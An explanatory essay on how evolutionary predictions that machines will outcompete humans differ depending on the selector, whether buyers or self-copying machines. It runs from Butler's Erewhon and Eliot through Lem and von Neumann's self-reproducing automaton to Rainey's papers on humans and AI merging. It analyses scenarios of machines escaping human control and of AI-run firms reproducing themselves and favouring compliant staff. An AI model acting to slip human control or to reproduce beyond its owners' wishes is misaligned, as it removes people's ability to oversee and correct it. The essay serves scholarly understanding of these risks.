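# Market Selection and Darwinian Selection in Predictions That Machines Will Outcompete Humans

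## Two ways machines can be selected

The idea that machines will displace humans through a process like evolution dates from 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper about it. Novelists, engineers, economists and AI researchers have since made similar predictions. Many of these predictions borrow Charles Darwin's vocabulary, but they do not all describe the same process. In some, machines spread because people buy and use them, while in others they spread by copying themselves and taking the energy and materials they need.

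In market selection, a machine or a design survives because buyers pay for it. The buyers are human at first, though a machine with money could also be a customer. In replicator-style selection, a line of machines survives by copying itself and getting resources, whether or not anyone wants it. This is what people usually mean when they call a prediction about machines Darwinian. In both processes, the selector is whatever determines which machines or designs continue and multiply. It can be a shopper, a breeder, a factory manager or a shortage of electricity.

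### Lewontin's three conditions

Perhaps the most commonly cited summary of natural selection, in the view of the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, is a short list by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, found three principles in Darwin's argument:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior (variation).
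2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble one another in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. A machine variant's fitness is the average number of copies or successors it leaves in one round of selection. Heritable variation means differences that pass to those copies or successors. A lineage is a series of machines or designs, each derived from an earlier one.

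The process stops if any of these conditions is missing. If a factory makes identical lawnmowers, buyers have nothing to choose between. If the mowers differ only in color and buyers don't care about color, no color outsells the others. If one model sells well because a rival's warehouse burned down, its successor inherits no advantage. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine* that most computer viruses don't meet the variation condition because their copying has no source of mutations, even though some spread faster than others.

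Lewontin stressed how general the principles are. They require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits can pass through culture as well as genes. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The principles apply whatever the reason one variant leaves more offspring than another.

An experiment that Lewontin described shows how much that last omission matters. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Without a chemical that interferes with copying, the original type and a mutant both doubled every 1.0 minutes. With the chemical, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant only 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that started level would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one within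 41 minutes. The molecules were the same in both mixtures, so their relative fitness depended on whether the experimenters had added the chemical.

Product markets can also meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich explain that many products compete for customers, most new products descend from older ones, and purchases determine which lines flourish and which die out. Wolves, weeds and bacteria meet the same conditions without customers. So a forecaster who shows that machines "evolve by natural selection" in this minimal sense must still identify who or what selects them before predicting whether the winners will be obedient or aggressive, useful or merely prolific.

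### Breeders, owners and the wild

In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 book on domesticated animals and plants, Darwin distinguished methodical, unconscious and natural selection according to who or what does the selecting.

In methodical selection, a breeder tries to change a breed toward a standard fixed in advance. Darwin's *The Origin of Species* (1859) gives the example of merino sheep in Saxony. Specialists there put each sheep on a table and examined it closely three times, some months apart, then bred only from the very best.

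Unconscious selection changes a breed without anyone planning the change. A man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, with no thought of altering the breed, but over centuries this changes it. Darwin also cited two flocks of Leicester sheep that their owners had bred purely from the same original stock for more than fifty years. The flocks came to look like different varieties, which neither owner had intended. Most people who buy machines select in this way. Someone who replaces a mower with a better one has no plan for the future of mowers. An engineer working to a written specification is closer to the Saxon sheep specialists, who selected with a plan.

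In natural selection, nobody chooses which animals survive. Darwin argued in *The Origin of Species* that if deer became the main prey in the season when wolves were hungriest, the swiftest and slimmest wolves would have the best chance of surviving. He compared this to the way owners have made greyhounds fast by breeding from fast dogs. Speed can therefore come from natural selection or from breeding, so an animal's speed alone doesn't show which one produced it.

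The two kinds of selection differ in who benefits. "Man selects only for his own good," Darwin wrote, whereas natural selection preserves what helps the organism itself and cannot modify one species solely for the good of another. His most telling example is the short-beaked tumbler, a fancy pigeon. He repeats a report that more chicks of the best birds died in the egg than hatched unaided, so fanciers helped them out. Without that help, a wild population could not have kept the beak. Both kinds of selection can also act on one herd at once, since animals that must find their own food for part of the year are under natural selection during those months, whatever their owner prefers.

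The usual test of whether a population is domesticated is whether humans control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich apply this test to AI. A domesticated animal is not necessarily safe or gentle, since dogs bred for fighting are as domesticated as spaniels. House cats, however, are only partly domesticated by this test, because the great majority choose their own mates.

A feral lineage descends from a domesticated one but now reproduces outside human control. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on such populations and finds that once people stop deliberately supporting reproduction, selection pressures change and evolution can be rapid. But the animals and plants do not simply turn back into their wild ancestors. Many live in farm fields and cities, and some still get food from people. California wild radish, a cross between the crop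 and a weedy relative, did better than either parent in test gardens in the region it has invaded. The review also conjectures that genes breeders favored for fast growth or high fertility often help a population after it escapes. If this conjecture about living things also held for machines, features that customers once paid for could later help a lineage that no longer had customers.

### Alchian and the firms that survive

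Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) gives the classic account of selection by markets. Economists at the time usually assumed that a firm takes whatever action brings the most profit. Alchian objected that a manager who cannot foresee the future cannot identify that action, because each option has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit but also a larger risk of heavy losses.

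Alchian proposed looking at results instead. Firms that make a profit survive and those that lose money disappear, whether their owners were clever or lucky. The profit need not be the largest possible, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors.

Armen Alchian asked readers to imagine thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit their drivers with foresight. But the fuel supply selects which cars keep moving, so if the gasoline moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route.

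As a second example, suppose wages rise and no employer adjusts his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labor per unit of capital have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per unit of capital. Machines could replace workers across an industry in this way without any employer deciding to replace anyone.

Alchian compared imitation of successful firms to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's paper, evolutionary economists claim it as a founding text, while mainstream economists value it as a defense of the assumption that firms maximize profit. The paper supports that assumption less than the mainstream reading suggests, because Alchian warned that a market can select only from what firms have actually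 tried, which may not include the best possible action. He also gave luck a large role, which makes a firm's age weak evidence of its merit. In his example, if a million pairs of people tossed coins all day, and each pair stopped once the loser of the first toss had drawn level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

Profits come mainly from customers, which makes this a theory of market selection. But customers' preferences only loosely determine which designs survive. A design that buyers love will disappear if it costs more to make than they will pay, though a firm with patient investors can sell at a loss for years.

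### Product, design and firm

Alchian wrote about firms, but predictions about machines often don't distinguish between the firm, the design and the individual product, which can fare quite differently. Philosophy of biology has terms for separating them. A replicator is the thing that gets copied. An interactor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains, interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that makes some replicators multiply more than others. In a market for mowers, the design is the replicator and the mower in the shop is the interactor. The mower never reproduces; the firm pays for the copying, and can itself prosper or fail.

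Selection at one level can work against selection at another. Lewontin describes a mold in which mutant particles crowd out the normal ones inside the cell, but a mold left with only mutant particles dies. Similarly, a product priced below cost may take over its market and bankrupt its maker. A design can survive its inventor's bankruptcy if rival firms copy it, and a firm can survive the failure of a design if it drops it in time. Firms also copy one another so freely that the family tree of products is far more tangled than that of most animals. Anyone who predicts that "the fittest machines" will win should say whether they mean the fittest products, designs or firms.

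### How shares change from round to round

A short formula gives the effect of one round of selection on the share of a population that belongs to a given design:

next share = present share × fitness ÷ average fitness

The average fitness is weighted by each design's current share. Designs with above-average fitness gain share, and those with below-average fitness lose it.

In an invented example, two designs, A and B, each make up half of all machines. A machines put all their effort into serving their buyers, while B machines do some useful work and spend the rest of their effort copying themselves. In the first case, buyers decide which machines the factories make more of, and the factories can prevent unauthorized copying. Buyers prefer A, so each A machine leads on average to 1.5 machines in the next round, and each B machine to 0.9. Average fitness in the first round is 0.5 × 1.5 +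 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.2, so A's share rises from 50% to 0.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 62.5% in the next.

If nobody controls the copying and machines multiply according to how well they copy themselves, the fitness values swap, so B has 1.5 and A has 0.9.

| Round | A's share if buyers decide | A's share if self-copying decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 7.2% |
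| 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The machines are identical in the two columns. Only the selector differs, and it reverses the outcome.

The change is fast because it compounds. Each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.67, so ten rounds multiply it by about 165. Real differences in fitness can be larger. Lewontin reports that in an evening primrose, pollen with one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen with the other. If nothing opposes this selection, the weaker version becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

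Shares depend only on the ratio of the fitness values, so they are a poor guide to absolute numbers. If buyers decide and each design starts with 1,000 machines, there would be about 57,700 of A and 350 of B after ten rounds. If the fitness values were 2.0 and 1.2 instead, the shares would be the same, but B's numbers would have grown sixfold. A lineage can therefore be "outcompeted" down to less than 1% of a population even as its numbers grow.

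The example is also simpler than any real market because it holds fitness constant, allows no new designs and leaves out luck. In practice, a machine may become more attractive as more people own one, so its fitness may change with its market share.

In a third case, buyers still decide, but they mistake B for the more useful design, perhaps because B has the better demonstration or its maker has the better advertising. Darwin wrote of breeders that "Man can act only on external and visible characters," and the same limit applies to people buying machines. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that a firm may beat its rivals by manipulating consumers rather than by satisfying them. B now has fitness 1.5 and A has 0.9, so after ten rounds B holds 99.4% of the population, the same share as when self-copying decided the outcome.

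So an observer who saw only the shares could not tell whether customers had been deceived or the machines were copying themselves regardless of what customers wanted. If the buyers learned the truth, the shares would change only in the first case. There, if buyers switched their orders to A in round ten, the two designs would be level again by round twenty, and A would hold 99.4% by round thirty.

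### Four questions for any prediction

A reader has to ask directly what the selector is, because neither the word "evolution" nor the identity of the winner reveals it. Four questions cover most of what the reader needs to ask. Pigeons are a convenient test case because the short-beaked tumbler and the street pigeon both come from domesticated stock, but the answers differ between them.

1. Who decides on copying? A fancier chooses which tumblers will mate, while street pigeons pair off by themselves. For a machine the decision may lie with a customer, a factory manager or the machine's own program.

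2. Whose wants define success? Whoever does the copying may be serving somebody else. A breeder who sells birds breeds what the customers like, and a factory manager orders more of whatever sells. In replicator-style selection nobody's wants set the standard, and a variant succeeds simply by leaving more copies.

3. Who supplies the resources? The tumbler eats the fancier's grain. The street pigeon lives largely on what people drop, so a lineage can depend on humans who have no say in its breeding. Machines need energy, materials and usually money. Anyone able to cut these off has some power over a lineage, even without controlling its reproduction.

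4. Would the lineage continue if humans stopped buying? Short-beaked tumblers would not last long without a fancier to help the chicks out of the egg, and street pigeons would carry on as before. If a line of machines would carry on too, a boycott cannot end it, and human buyers are no longer its selector, whatever part they played in its origin. That alone does not make the selection replicator-style, because the remaining customers could be other machines.

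## Samuel Butler: machines chosen by the people who use them

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read *The Origin of Species*. In December 1862 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, printed his dialogue explaining Darwin's theory, later collected in the posthumous *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). One speaker describes cats that settlers brought from Europe. The cats multiply while there is plenty to eat, and then famine kills the weaker and less cunning ones, much as culling improves a flock of sheep. Darwin recommended the dialogue to a magazine editor for its "clear and accurate" view of his theory. When Butler wrote about machines six months later, he understood natural selection well enough to know that he was replacing it with a different process.

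### "Subservience to the use of man"

Butler wrote to the *Press* on June 13, 1863 under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machines as a new kingdom of nature beside the animals and plants. The ancestor of this kingdom was the lever, and its most imposing member was the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the day. Butler regretted that he knew too little to sort machines into genera and species, or to show how "subservience to the use of man" had shaped them as natural selection shaped living things.

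That phrase identifies the selector, since a design continues because people find it useful. Three years earlier, the American botanist Asa Gray had blurred this point while explaining Darwin. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, Gray imagined boats that could breed, with people choosing the best sorts for each use and the rest dying out. He called this natural selection, but people were doing the choosing, and Butler saw that this needed a different name.

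Butler illustrated the difference with his tobacco pipe. The small knob under the bowl had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the hot pipe from marking the table, and it shrank once it fell out of use. He wrote in a footnote that such leftovers are rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts faster. He considered natural selection slower but surer: "Man may make mistakes; in the long run nature never does so." Natural selection has no aim, so it can't be right or mistaken. But he was right that buyers can drop a useless part within a few years, while an animal species may carry one for thousands of generations.

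Butler expected the same process to select between whole designs. Watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and if everyone came to use watches, clocks would die out like the early reptiles. This would happen because people stopped ordering clocks, even if watches never attacked them or took their brass.

Yet Butler also predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world." He did not expect them to rebel. They were improving far faster than any animal, and people were steadily giving them the power to regulate themselves, which he thought would do for machines what intellect has done for humans. More people every day were also spending their working lives tending machines. Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and thought they would probably be better off for it. He predicted that machines would treat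 people kindly because they would depend on them for food, repairs and the delivery of their young.

Butler contradicted himself about this last service. He wrote that the birth of machines "will remain always in our hands," but a few lines later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs of their own, because people would like nothing better than a fertile union between two steam engines. Humans keep a hold over their supposed rulers as long as machines need people to build them. If machines learn to build themselves, humans will lose that hold through work they paid for.

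Butler described the human future as a "state of domestication." By the usual test of domestication, which is control over reproduction, the machines in his letter are the domesticated ones, because people decide which engines to build more of and engines have no control over which people have children. Domesticated machines could still dominate people in other ways, but Butler's comparison with horses and dogs assumes that machines will come to domesticate people, and he had not yet explained how that would happen.

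Butler ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that anyone who says this is impossible has proved that the servitude has begun. The argument is clever but incomplete, since a reader who could give up machines may still refuse because they are worth having.

### Machines as limbs

By 1865 Butler was back in London, and on July 29 the *Press* printed his "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's work"). It opens with a glass of hot whisky, but Butler told a friend that he had written it "upon tea, not upon whiskey," and had weighed nearly every sentence.

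This time Butler called it a mistake to treat machines as separate creatures and expect their triumph. He attributed this mistake to "a previous correspondent of this paper," who was Butler himself. He now argued that machines are limbs that humans have added to their own bodies. An ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. Humans are therefore "machinate" mammals, who change much faster by inventing limbs than any animal does by growing them.

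Butler brings natural selection back in this version. He wrote that our ancestors added the plow, the spade and the ship to their bodies, and that natural selection preserved these new limbs. He must mean that people who had them did better than people who did not. The competitors are now people together with their tools, whereas in 1863 they were individual machines.

Treating machines as limbs also shifts power from the machines to their owners. The fear of mechanical masters disappears, since no one asks whether a man serves his own leg, but Butler found a new inequality between people. He wrote that the real varieties of the human species are the rich and the poor, because a rich man can attach a steamship to himself and a poor man can't. He proposed to measure people by the horse-power they can pay for, which made the Rothschilds "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever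 yet seen." Though a joke, the proposal raises the serious question of who owns a machine that seems to have power over people.

### "The Book of the Machines"

In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave both views to inhabitants of an imaginary country. A traveler there learns that a treatise persuaded the people to destroy almost all their machinery some five hundred years earlier, and translates long extracts from it. The treatise's author says he fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine.

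He first argues that machines could become conscious, since consciousness once arose on a planet that had none. He later considers the best objection to his case, which is that machines must always remain inferior because they exist only by serving human wants, and any machine that stops serving is "doomed to extinction." He agrees that machines exist only by serving people but denies that this will keep them inferior, because "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master." He says humanity would be extinct in six weeks if every machine, tool and scrap of clothing vanished, together with the knowledge of how to make more. Steam had also allowed the population to grow, he adds, so withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without adding any food.

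The treatise adds a mechanism that Butler had not given in 1863. Animals improve because they struggle with one another and the weaker die. Machines cannot struggle, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them." Anyone who fails to encourage good machines and scrap bad ones falls behind competitors, suffers and perhaps dies.

This describes two kinds of selection working together. People choose among machines, and competition selects among people by how well they choose. Suppose that one weaving firm in ten uses power looms, and that each of these firms leaves 1.2 successors per round for every one left by a firm without them. After 20 rounds, firms with power looms make up 81% of all firms, and after 40 rounds, 99%. As with Alchian's employers, this can happen even if no owner changes his mind about looms. *Babbage Meets Darwin* accordingly reads the joint evolution of people and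 machines in *Erewhon* as "driven by market economics."

Opponents in Erewhon objected that machines have no reproductive system because humans make them. The author replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. If the bee is part of the clover's system, the author asks, "then why not we part of that of the machines?" It also doesn't matter, in the author's view, that one thimble never produces another. A butterfly lays an egg rather than another butterfly, and a steam engine is like a city in which each part has its own special breeders.

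The clover comparison answers the objection it was meant for by showing that needing a helper does not rule out reproduction, but it supports the larger argument less well. Clover attracts bees with nectar, and plants that reward them poorly tend to get fewer visits, so bees are more like its customers than its slaves. Unlike bees with clover, people can also redesign machines or agree to do without them.

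A more worrying passage describes engines that had recently become able to oil themselves, signal what they needed and hold their own speed with a governor, a device that adjusts the supply of steam. The author warns that people were selecting these features "for perpetuity." Each one saved the owner attention or wages, so customers were paying to make their own involvement less necessary.

Many Erewhonians were content with this prospect. They expected the machines to keep humans as humans keep domestic animals, with better food and clothing at a lower price, as long as humans remained "in any way profitable to the machines." The author doesn't dispute that humans would be comfortable, but he shrinks "with as much horror" from the thought that anything could surpass his descendants as from the thought that his ancestors were not human. His case for destroying three centuries of inventions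 therefore rests on pride as well as on danger. Readers who accept descent from apes, as Butler did, have a reason to distrust that pride, because it also leads the author to recoil from the idea of non-human ancestors.

Only one opponent made a serious reply, and he used the argument of "Lucubratio Ebria." He argued that machines are detached limbs and that civilization advanced along with them. He feared instead that machines would weaken competition between people by making them more equal in strength, so that people with inferior bodies would survive and have children, and the human body might waste away. He lost the debate, and after years of wrangling over whether to spare a certain mangle used by washerwomen, all parties agreed to destroy the inventions of the previous 271 years, which narrowly included the mangle.

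Before that limit could take hold, civil war killed about half the population. The party that wanted to abolish machines used every known military improvement and invented several new weapons. Butler does not comment on this detail, but it supports the treatise better than most of its arguments do, because even the opponents of machines needed them to fight the war.

### What Butler told Darwin

*Erewhon* appeared at the end of March 1872, and some reviewers took the machine chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin on May 11. He called the theory that machines would supplant humans "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun." He said he had put it in the book to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler,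 later a bishop, defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. Samuel Butler said he had hidden this aim because the book already contained as much heresy as it could bear, and because explaining it would have made the chapters less plausible and less funny.

Butler admired Darwin and had good reason to soothe him, so the letter is not neutral evidence. But a month later he again denied laughing at Darwin, this time publicly, in the preface to the second edition. There he hinted that his target was another book's "specious misuse of analogy."

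Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, calls *Erewhon* an exercise in irony but analyzes its arguments as if Butler meant them, because he thinks little depends on whether Butler was sincere. He thinks Darwin's blending of artificial and natural selection is one of the book's targets, but that the book is less critical of Darwin than people suppose. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, describes Butler as a satirist "captured by a serious thought," but is referring to his later books on heredity. Butler did not seriously believe the idea behind the first of these, *Life and Habit*, when he began it, but he was completely in earnest by the end.

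If either of Butler's theories about machines grew serious, it was probably the one about limbs. Looking back in 1901, he credited the article presenting that theory, which saw machines "from a different point of view," with leading to *Life and Habit*. He also rewrote the 1863 letter twice, for a London paper in 1865 and again for *Erewhon*, which suggests that it was more than a joke. But he disowned its conclusion, so it is a mistake to cite him as believing that machines would take over. That still leaves open how much of the argument is sound.

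### From useful to master

Butler admitted to some distortion, which is most likely in his verbs. When he writes "They serve that they may rule", he implies that steam engines have a plan, but a good part of his argument holds even if they don't.

Suppose two rival cloth mills each earn £100 a year without steam. If only one installs an engine, it earns £140 and the other £50. If both do, the price of cloth falls, each has an engine to pay for, and each earns £80. Each mill earns more with steam whatever its rival does, so both install it and both end up poorer than they began. Neither can go back alone without its earnings falling to £50. Competition with the other mill keeps each owner using steam, though an onlooker might say that the engines had enslaved them both.

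The owners could still agree to scrap both engines, which would restore £100 to each. But the dependence described in the treatise could make that unprofitable. If nobody remembers after thirty years how to run a mill by hand, and scrapping both engines would leave each owner with £60, they would lose money even by acting together. Competition among human users is enough to produce this result, and the machines could be entirely passive. In Butler's version most users also gain in comfort, which makes them still less likely to stop using the machines.

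However, machines do not become masters just because people depend on them, as Butler's own example shows. He wrote in 1863 that if all the animals in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful. People depended on their sheep without being ruled by them. A farmer is the master because he decides which sheep live and breed, and they have no such control over him.

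The stoker who shovels coal all day obeys the railway company that pays him, not the engine. "Lucubratio Ebria" would suggest that if he hates the work, his quarrel is with his employer. The engine would be the master only if it made decisions that people could not overrule.

Market selection might bring machines part of the way there. Buyers like machines that regulate themselves, and if a machine ever decided faster or better than a manager, firms that kept the manager in charge would lose out to their competitors. This could all happen without machines building other machines. But as long as humans build them, humans can still refuse to, whatever they lose by it. The difficulty is getting everyone to refuse together. The Erewhonians managed it, but they lived behind a mountain range with no rival nearby, and even they were not safe in Butler's story. As Atmore recounts, the traveler goes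 home and proposes to ship them to Queensland as indentured labor for the sugar plantations.

Machines would need to reproduce on their own only to go from governing humans to doing without them. As long as people mine the coal and assemble the engines, machines that ruined humanity would have no successors. They could still ruin people whose work they didn't depend on, such as hand weavers. The contented Erewhonians took comfort in this mutual dependence, but that comfort would last only until machines could fuel and build themselves, as George Eliot imagined in her 1879 reply to such ideas.

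### Rainey: humans and AI as one unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has recently asked what happens when people and their tools succeed or fail together. He studies the major transitions in evolution, in which things that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger individual. For instance, the cells of animals and plants arose when one microbe came to live inside another.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that humans and AI could combine in this way with surprisingly little effort. AI devices do not reproduce, but suppose a law required everyone to carry one and required parents to copy its contents onto a device for each child. The pairs of person and device would then meet Lewontin's three conditions as units: they would differ from one another, some would leave more children than others, and the children's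 pairs would resemble their parents'. At first only the device would depend on the human, but Rainey expects selection on the pair to rapidly make the dependence mutual.

His evidence that rules imposed from outside can keep two partners together comes from bacteria. The experimenters filled 60 small wells with a mixture of two strains, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Every 48 hours they kept 30 mixtures and started two new ones from each. The faster-growing green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds when they picked the 30 at random, but both strains survived when they picked the most evenly mixed.

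The mixture lasted because the experimenters kept selecting it. Rainey relies on mathematical models for the claim that partners would eventually stay together unaided. The timescale is also a problem, because 35 rounds took the bacteria 70 days, but 35 human generations take almost 900 years. Over that time a family's inherited AI would have to compete with newer products from outside the family, and a child who replaced it with a better one would break the line of inheritance. Unless the law also banned the replacement, market selection among products would normally act long before natural selection among families had much effect.

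Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, discusses the parent-to-child case alongside two others. In one, AI systems copy themselves and evolve as separate lineages, which then form partnerships with humans. In the other, AI does not reproduce but persists and changes the conditions under which humans evolve. He thinks today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, broadly fit this last description because developers retrain and update them. Each updated model loosely succeeds the previous one, as a new mower succeeds an old one, but Rainey does not count that as reproduction.

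He also suggests that combinations of businesses and AI could evolve without waiting for human generations. Businesses compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system stored a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of deciding, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a similar firm. Competition could then favor the combinations of business and AI that most reliably reproduce, and firms would select and keep employees who comply with the system. This is close to the treatise in *Erewhon*, with firms in place of individual competitors. Firms would still need customers, since one that copied itself but sold nothing would run out of money.

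Like "Lucubratio Ebria," Rainey's papers treat the human and the tool as one competitor, but Rainey does not assume, as Butler did, that the human would direct the tool. One of the two microbes that formed our cells gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having invented AI would not protect them. The servant would again become the master, without any machine scheming to bring it about, but this depends on selection acting on the combination as a whole. The Max Planck Society, in *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), stresses that the paper sets out conditions for recognizing such a change and does not predict it.

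### The four questions

| | Machines in the 1863 letter and *Erewhon* | Rainey's AI passed from parent to child | Rainey's firms built around AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on copying? | The people who order and build machines | Lawmakers and parents | Whoever opens the new firm, perhaps later the AI |
| Whose wants define success? | Those of users | Nobody's: a pair succeeds by leaving more children | Mainly those of customers |
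| Who supplies the resources? | Miners, stokers and mechanics | The family | Customers and investors |
| Would the lineage continue if humans stopped buying? | No, unless machines learn to build and fuel themselves | Yes, while parents keep copying it | No, unless other machines become customers |

These answers imply that Butler's machines are under market selection, even when he describes them as rulers. In 1872, machines were already beginning to consume resources directly. In the treatise, a spade "eats" through the stomach of the man who digs with it, whereas a steam engine burns its own food. But men still had to dig the coal and carry it to the furnace.

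In Butler's story, the Erewhonians stopped building machines, and the machines did not continue without them. About two hundred years before the traveler's visit, scholars began collecting the surviving fragments and writing treatises on what each had been for. They put the fragments in museums and did not think of making more machines.

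## Machines that reproduce without customers, from George Eliot to NASA

Butler's Erewhonians could get rid of their machines by no longer building them. In *Shadows of the Coming Race*, a short dialogue in her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the novelist George Eliot considered machines that would be harder to get rid of. Later writers and engineers worked out how a machine might build its own successors from materials around it, without a customer ordering them.

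### "When we cease, they cease"

Eliot's narrator watches a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the bad ones, and wonders whether steel organisms will one day replace people. His friend Trost answers much as Butler had in "Lucubratio Ebria." He says that machines are extensions of the human body, that they need people to build them, feed them and read their results, and that they would cease if people did.

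The narrator points out that Trost himself expects machines to need less and less tending, and that inventions have effects their inventors did not foresee. So a machine might come to find the material to replace its own worn parts, and then to reproduce by splitting or budding, "either by man's contrivance or as an unforeseen result." After that, the narrator says, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field."

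But most of the harm comes earlier, while the machines still serve people. They leave humans with too little to do, so the population shrinks and nearly everyone becomes "pale, pulpy, and cretinous." The clever few wear out their nerves trying to follow what the machines discover. People presumably adopted these machines because they saved labor, so something like market selection causes most of the decline and replicator-style selection completes it. This first stage relies on the idea that idleness makes each generation feebler than the last, which modern genetics does not support.

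The second stage doesn't explain why machines that reproduce would harm humans. Such machines may be under selection among themselves, but this hurts humans only if the machines take something humans need, or attack or poison them. Oaks and sparrows both reproduce, and neither has driven out the other. Eliot's narrator never says what people and machines would compete for. He adds that the winners might have no consciousness, and that a planet could be full of "mute orations" with nobody to enjoy the silence. In that case the successful machines would not satisfy anyone's wants, including their own.

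The narrator then disowns the argument, saying of its premises, "Nobody really holds them." Butler suspected Eliot of taking the idea from *Erewhon*, though according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, it is quite possible that she reached it independently.

Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, had already described machines that depend on getting fuel in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. He imagined a machine that learns by tightening the bands between wheels that often turn together. It might also make others like itself, with slight accidental differences, and those best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and run longest. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But Marshall was asking how much of the mind a mechanism could explain, not forecasting the end of humanity, and his talk wasn't published until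 1994.

### Lem's flies

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem asked what kind of machine such a process would favor. In *The Invincible* (1964), a spaceship's crew lands on the desert planet Regis III to find out what happened to their sister ship. The crew's biologist, Lauda, proposes that an alien ship landed there millions of years earlier with robots on board. In his account, the aliens died, but the robots went on repairing and building machines with nobody to serve. They fought one another, and the conflict changed them over many generations.

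Tiny metal "flies" that could run on sunlight outcompeted the large, clever machines. A single fly can do very little, but when something disturbs them they gather into clouds, and a cloud produces a magnetic field strong enough to erase the memory of a brain or a computer. The crew of the first ship died because they no longer knew how to look after themselves.

The flies are a feral lineage, since their ancestors worked for a crew. Customers would have chosen the clever machines, but none were left. Simple machines can win such a contest even if they often die. Suppose nine in ten large machines survive each year, and each survivor then makes one copy. Six in ten small machines survive each month, and each survivor then makes one copy. After a year, there are 1.8 times as many large machines as at the start, and 8.9 times as many small ones.

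Lem gave the flies a weapon that works best against brains, so his story can't show that simple machines generally beat clever ones. It does show that anyone who expects machine evolution to produce ever greater intelligence needs to explain why the benefits of intelligence would outweigh the resources it requires. The flies ignore whatever doesn't disturb them and don't set out to conquer anyone. The ship's navigator, Rohan, comes to think that humans should leave the planet to them.

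### Von Neumann's automaton

Neither Eliot nor Lem explained how a machine could copy itself, and there seemed to be a logical obstacle. To build a duplicate, a machine needs a plan of itself. But the plan is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann had found a way around this by 1948. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, describes his design, which has four parts:

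- a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in the right order;
- a description, which is a tape carrying a coded plan of the constructor, copier and controller, but not of the tape itself.

Reproduction then takes three steps:

1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller out of loose parts.
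2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which makes a second tape.
3. The controller puts the second tape into the new machine and switches it on.

The new machine has all four parts and can repeat the process. The machine avoids an endless series of plans because it uses the tape in two ways, first as instructions and then as a row of marks to copy. Cells also use DNA in these two ways, but von Neumann worked out the logic before biologists knew DNA's structure.

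The double use of the tape also explains heredity. Suppose the copier makes a mistake, so that a new machine's tape specifies an arm 12 centimeters long instead of 10. The machine's own arm is still 10 centimeters, because the constructor built it from the old tape. But its descendants will have 12-centimeter arms and tapes that specify them. If an accident bends the arm instead, the tape doesn't change and the offspring have straight arms. A machine with a different design could pass on a bent arm. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports that the automata theorist Richard Laing later designed machines that inspect their own bodies and copy what they find.

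The effect of an error depends on where it falls on the tape. The tape can also describe an extra device that does some useful job. An error in that description produces a line of machines that reproduce as before but do the job differently. An error in the description of the copier may leave the offspring sterile, ending the line.

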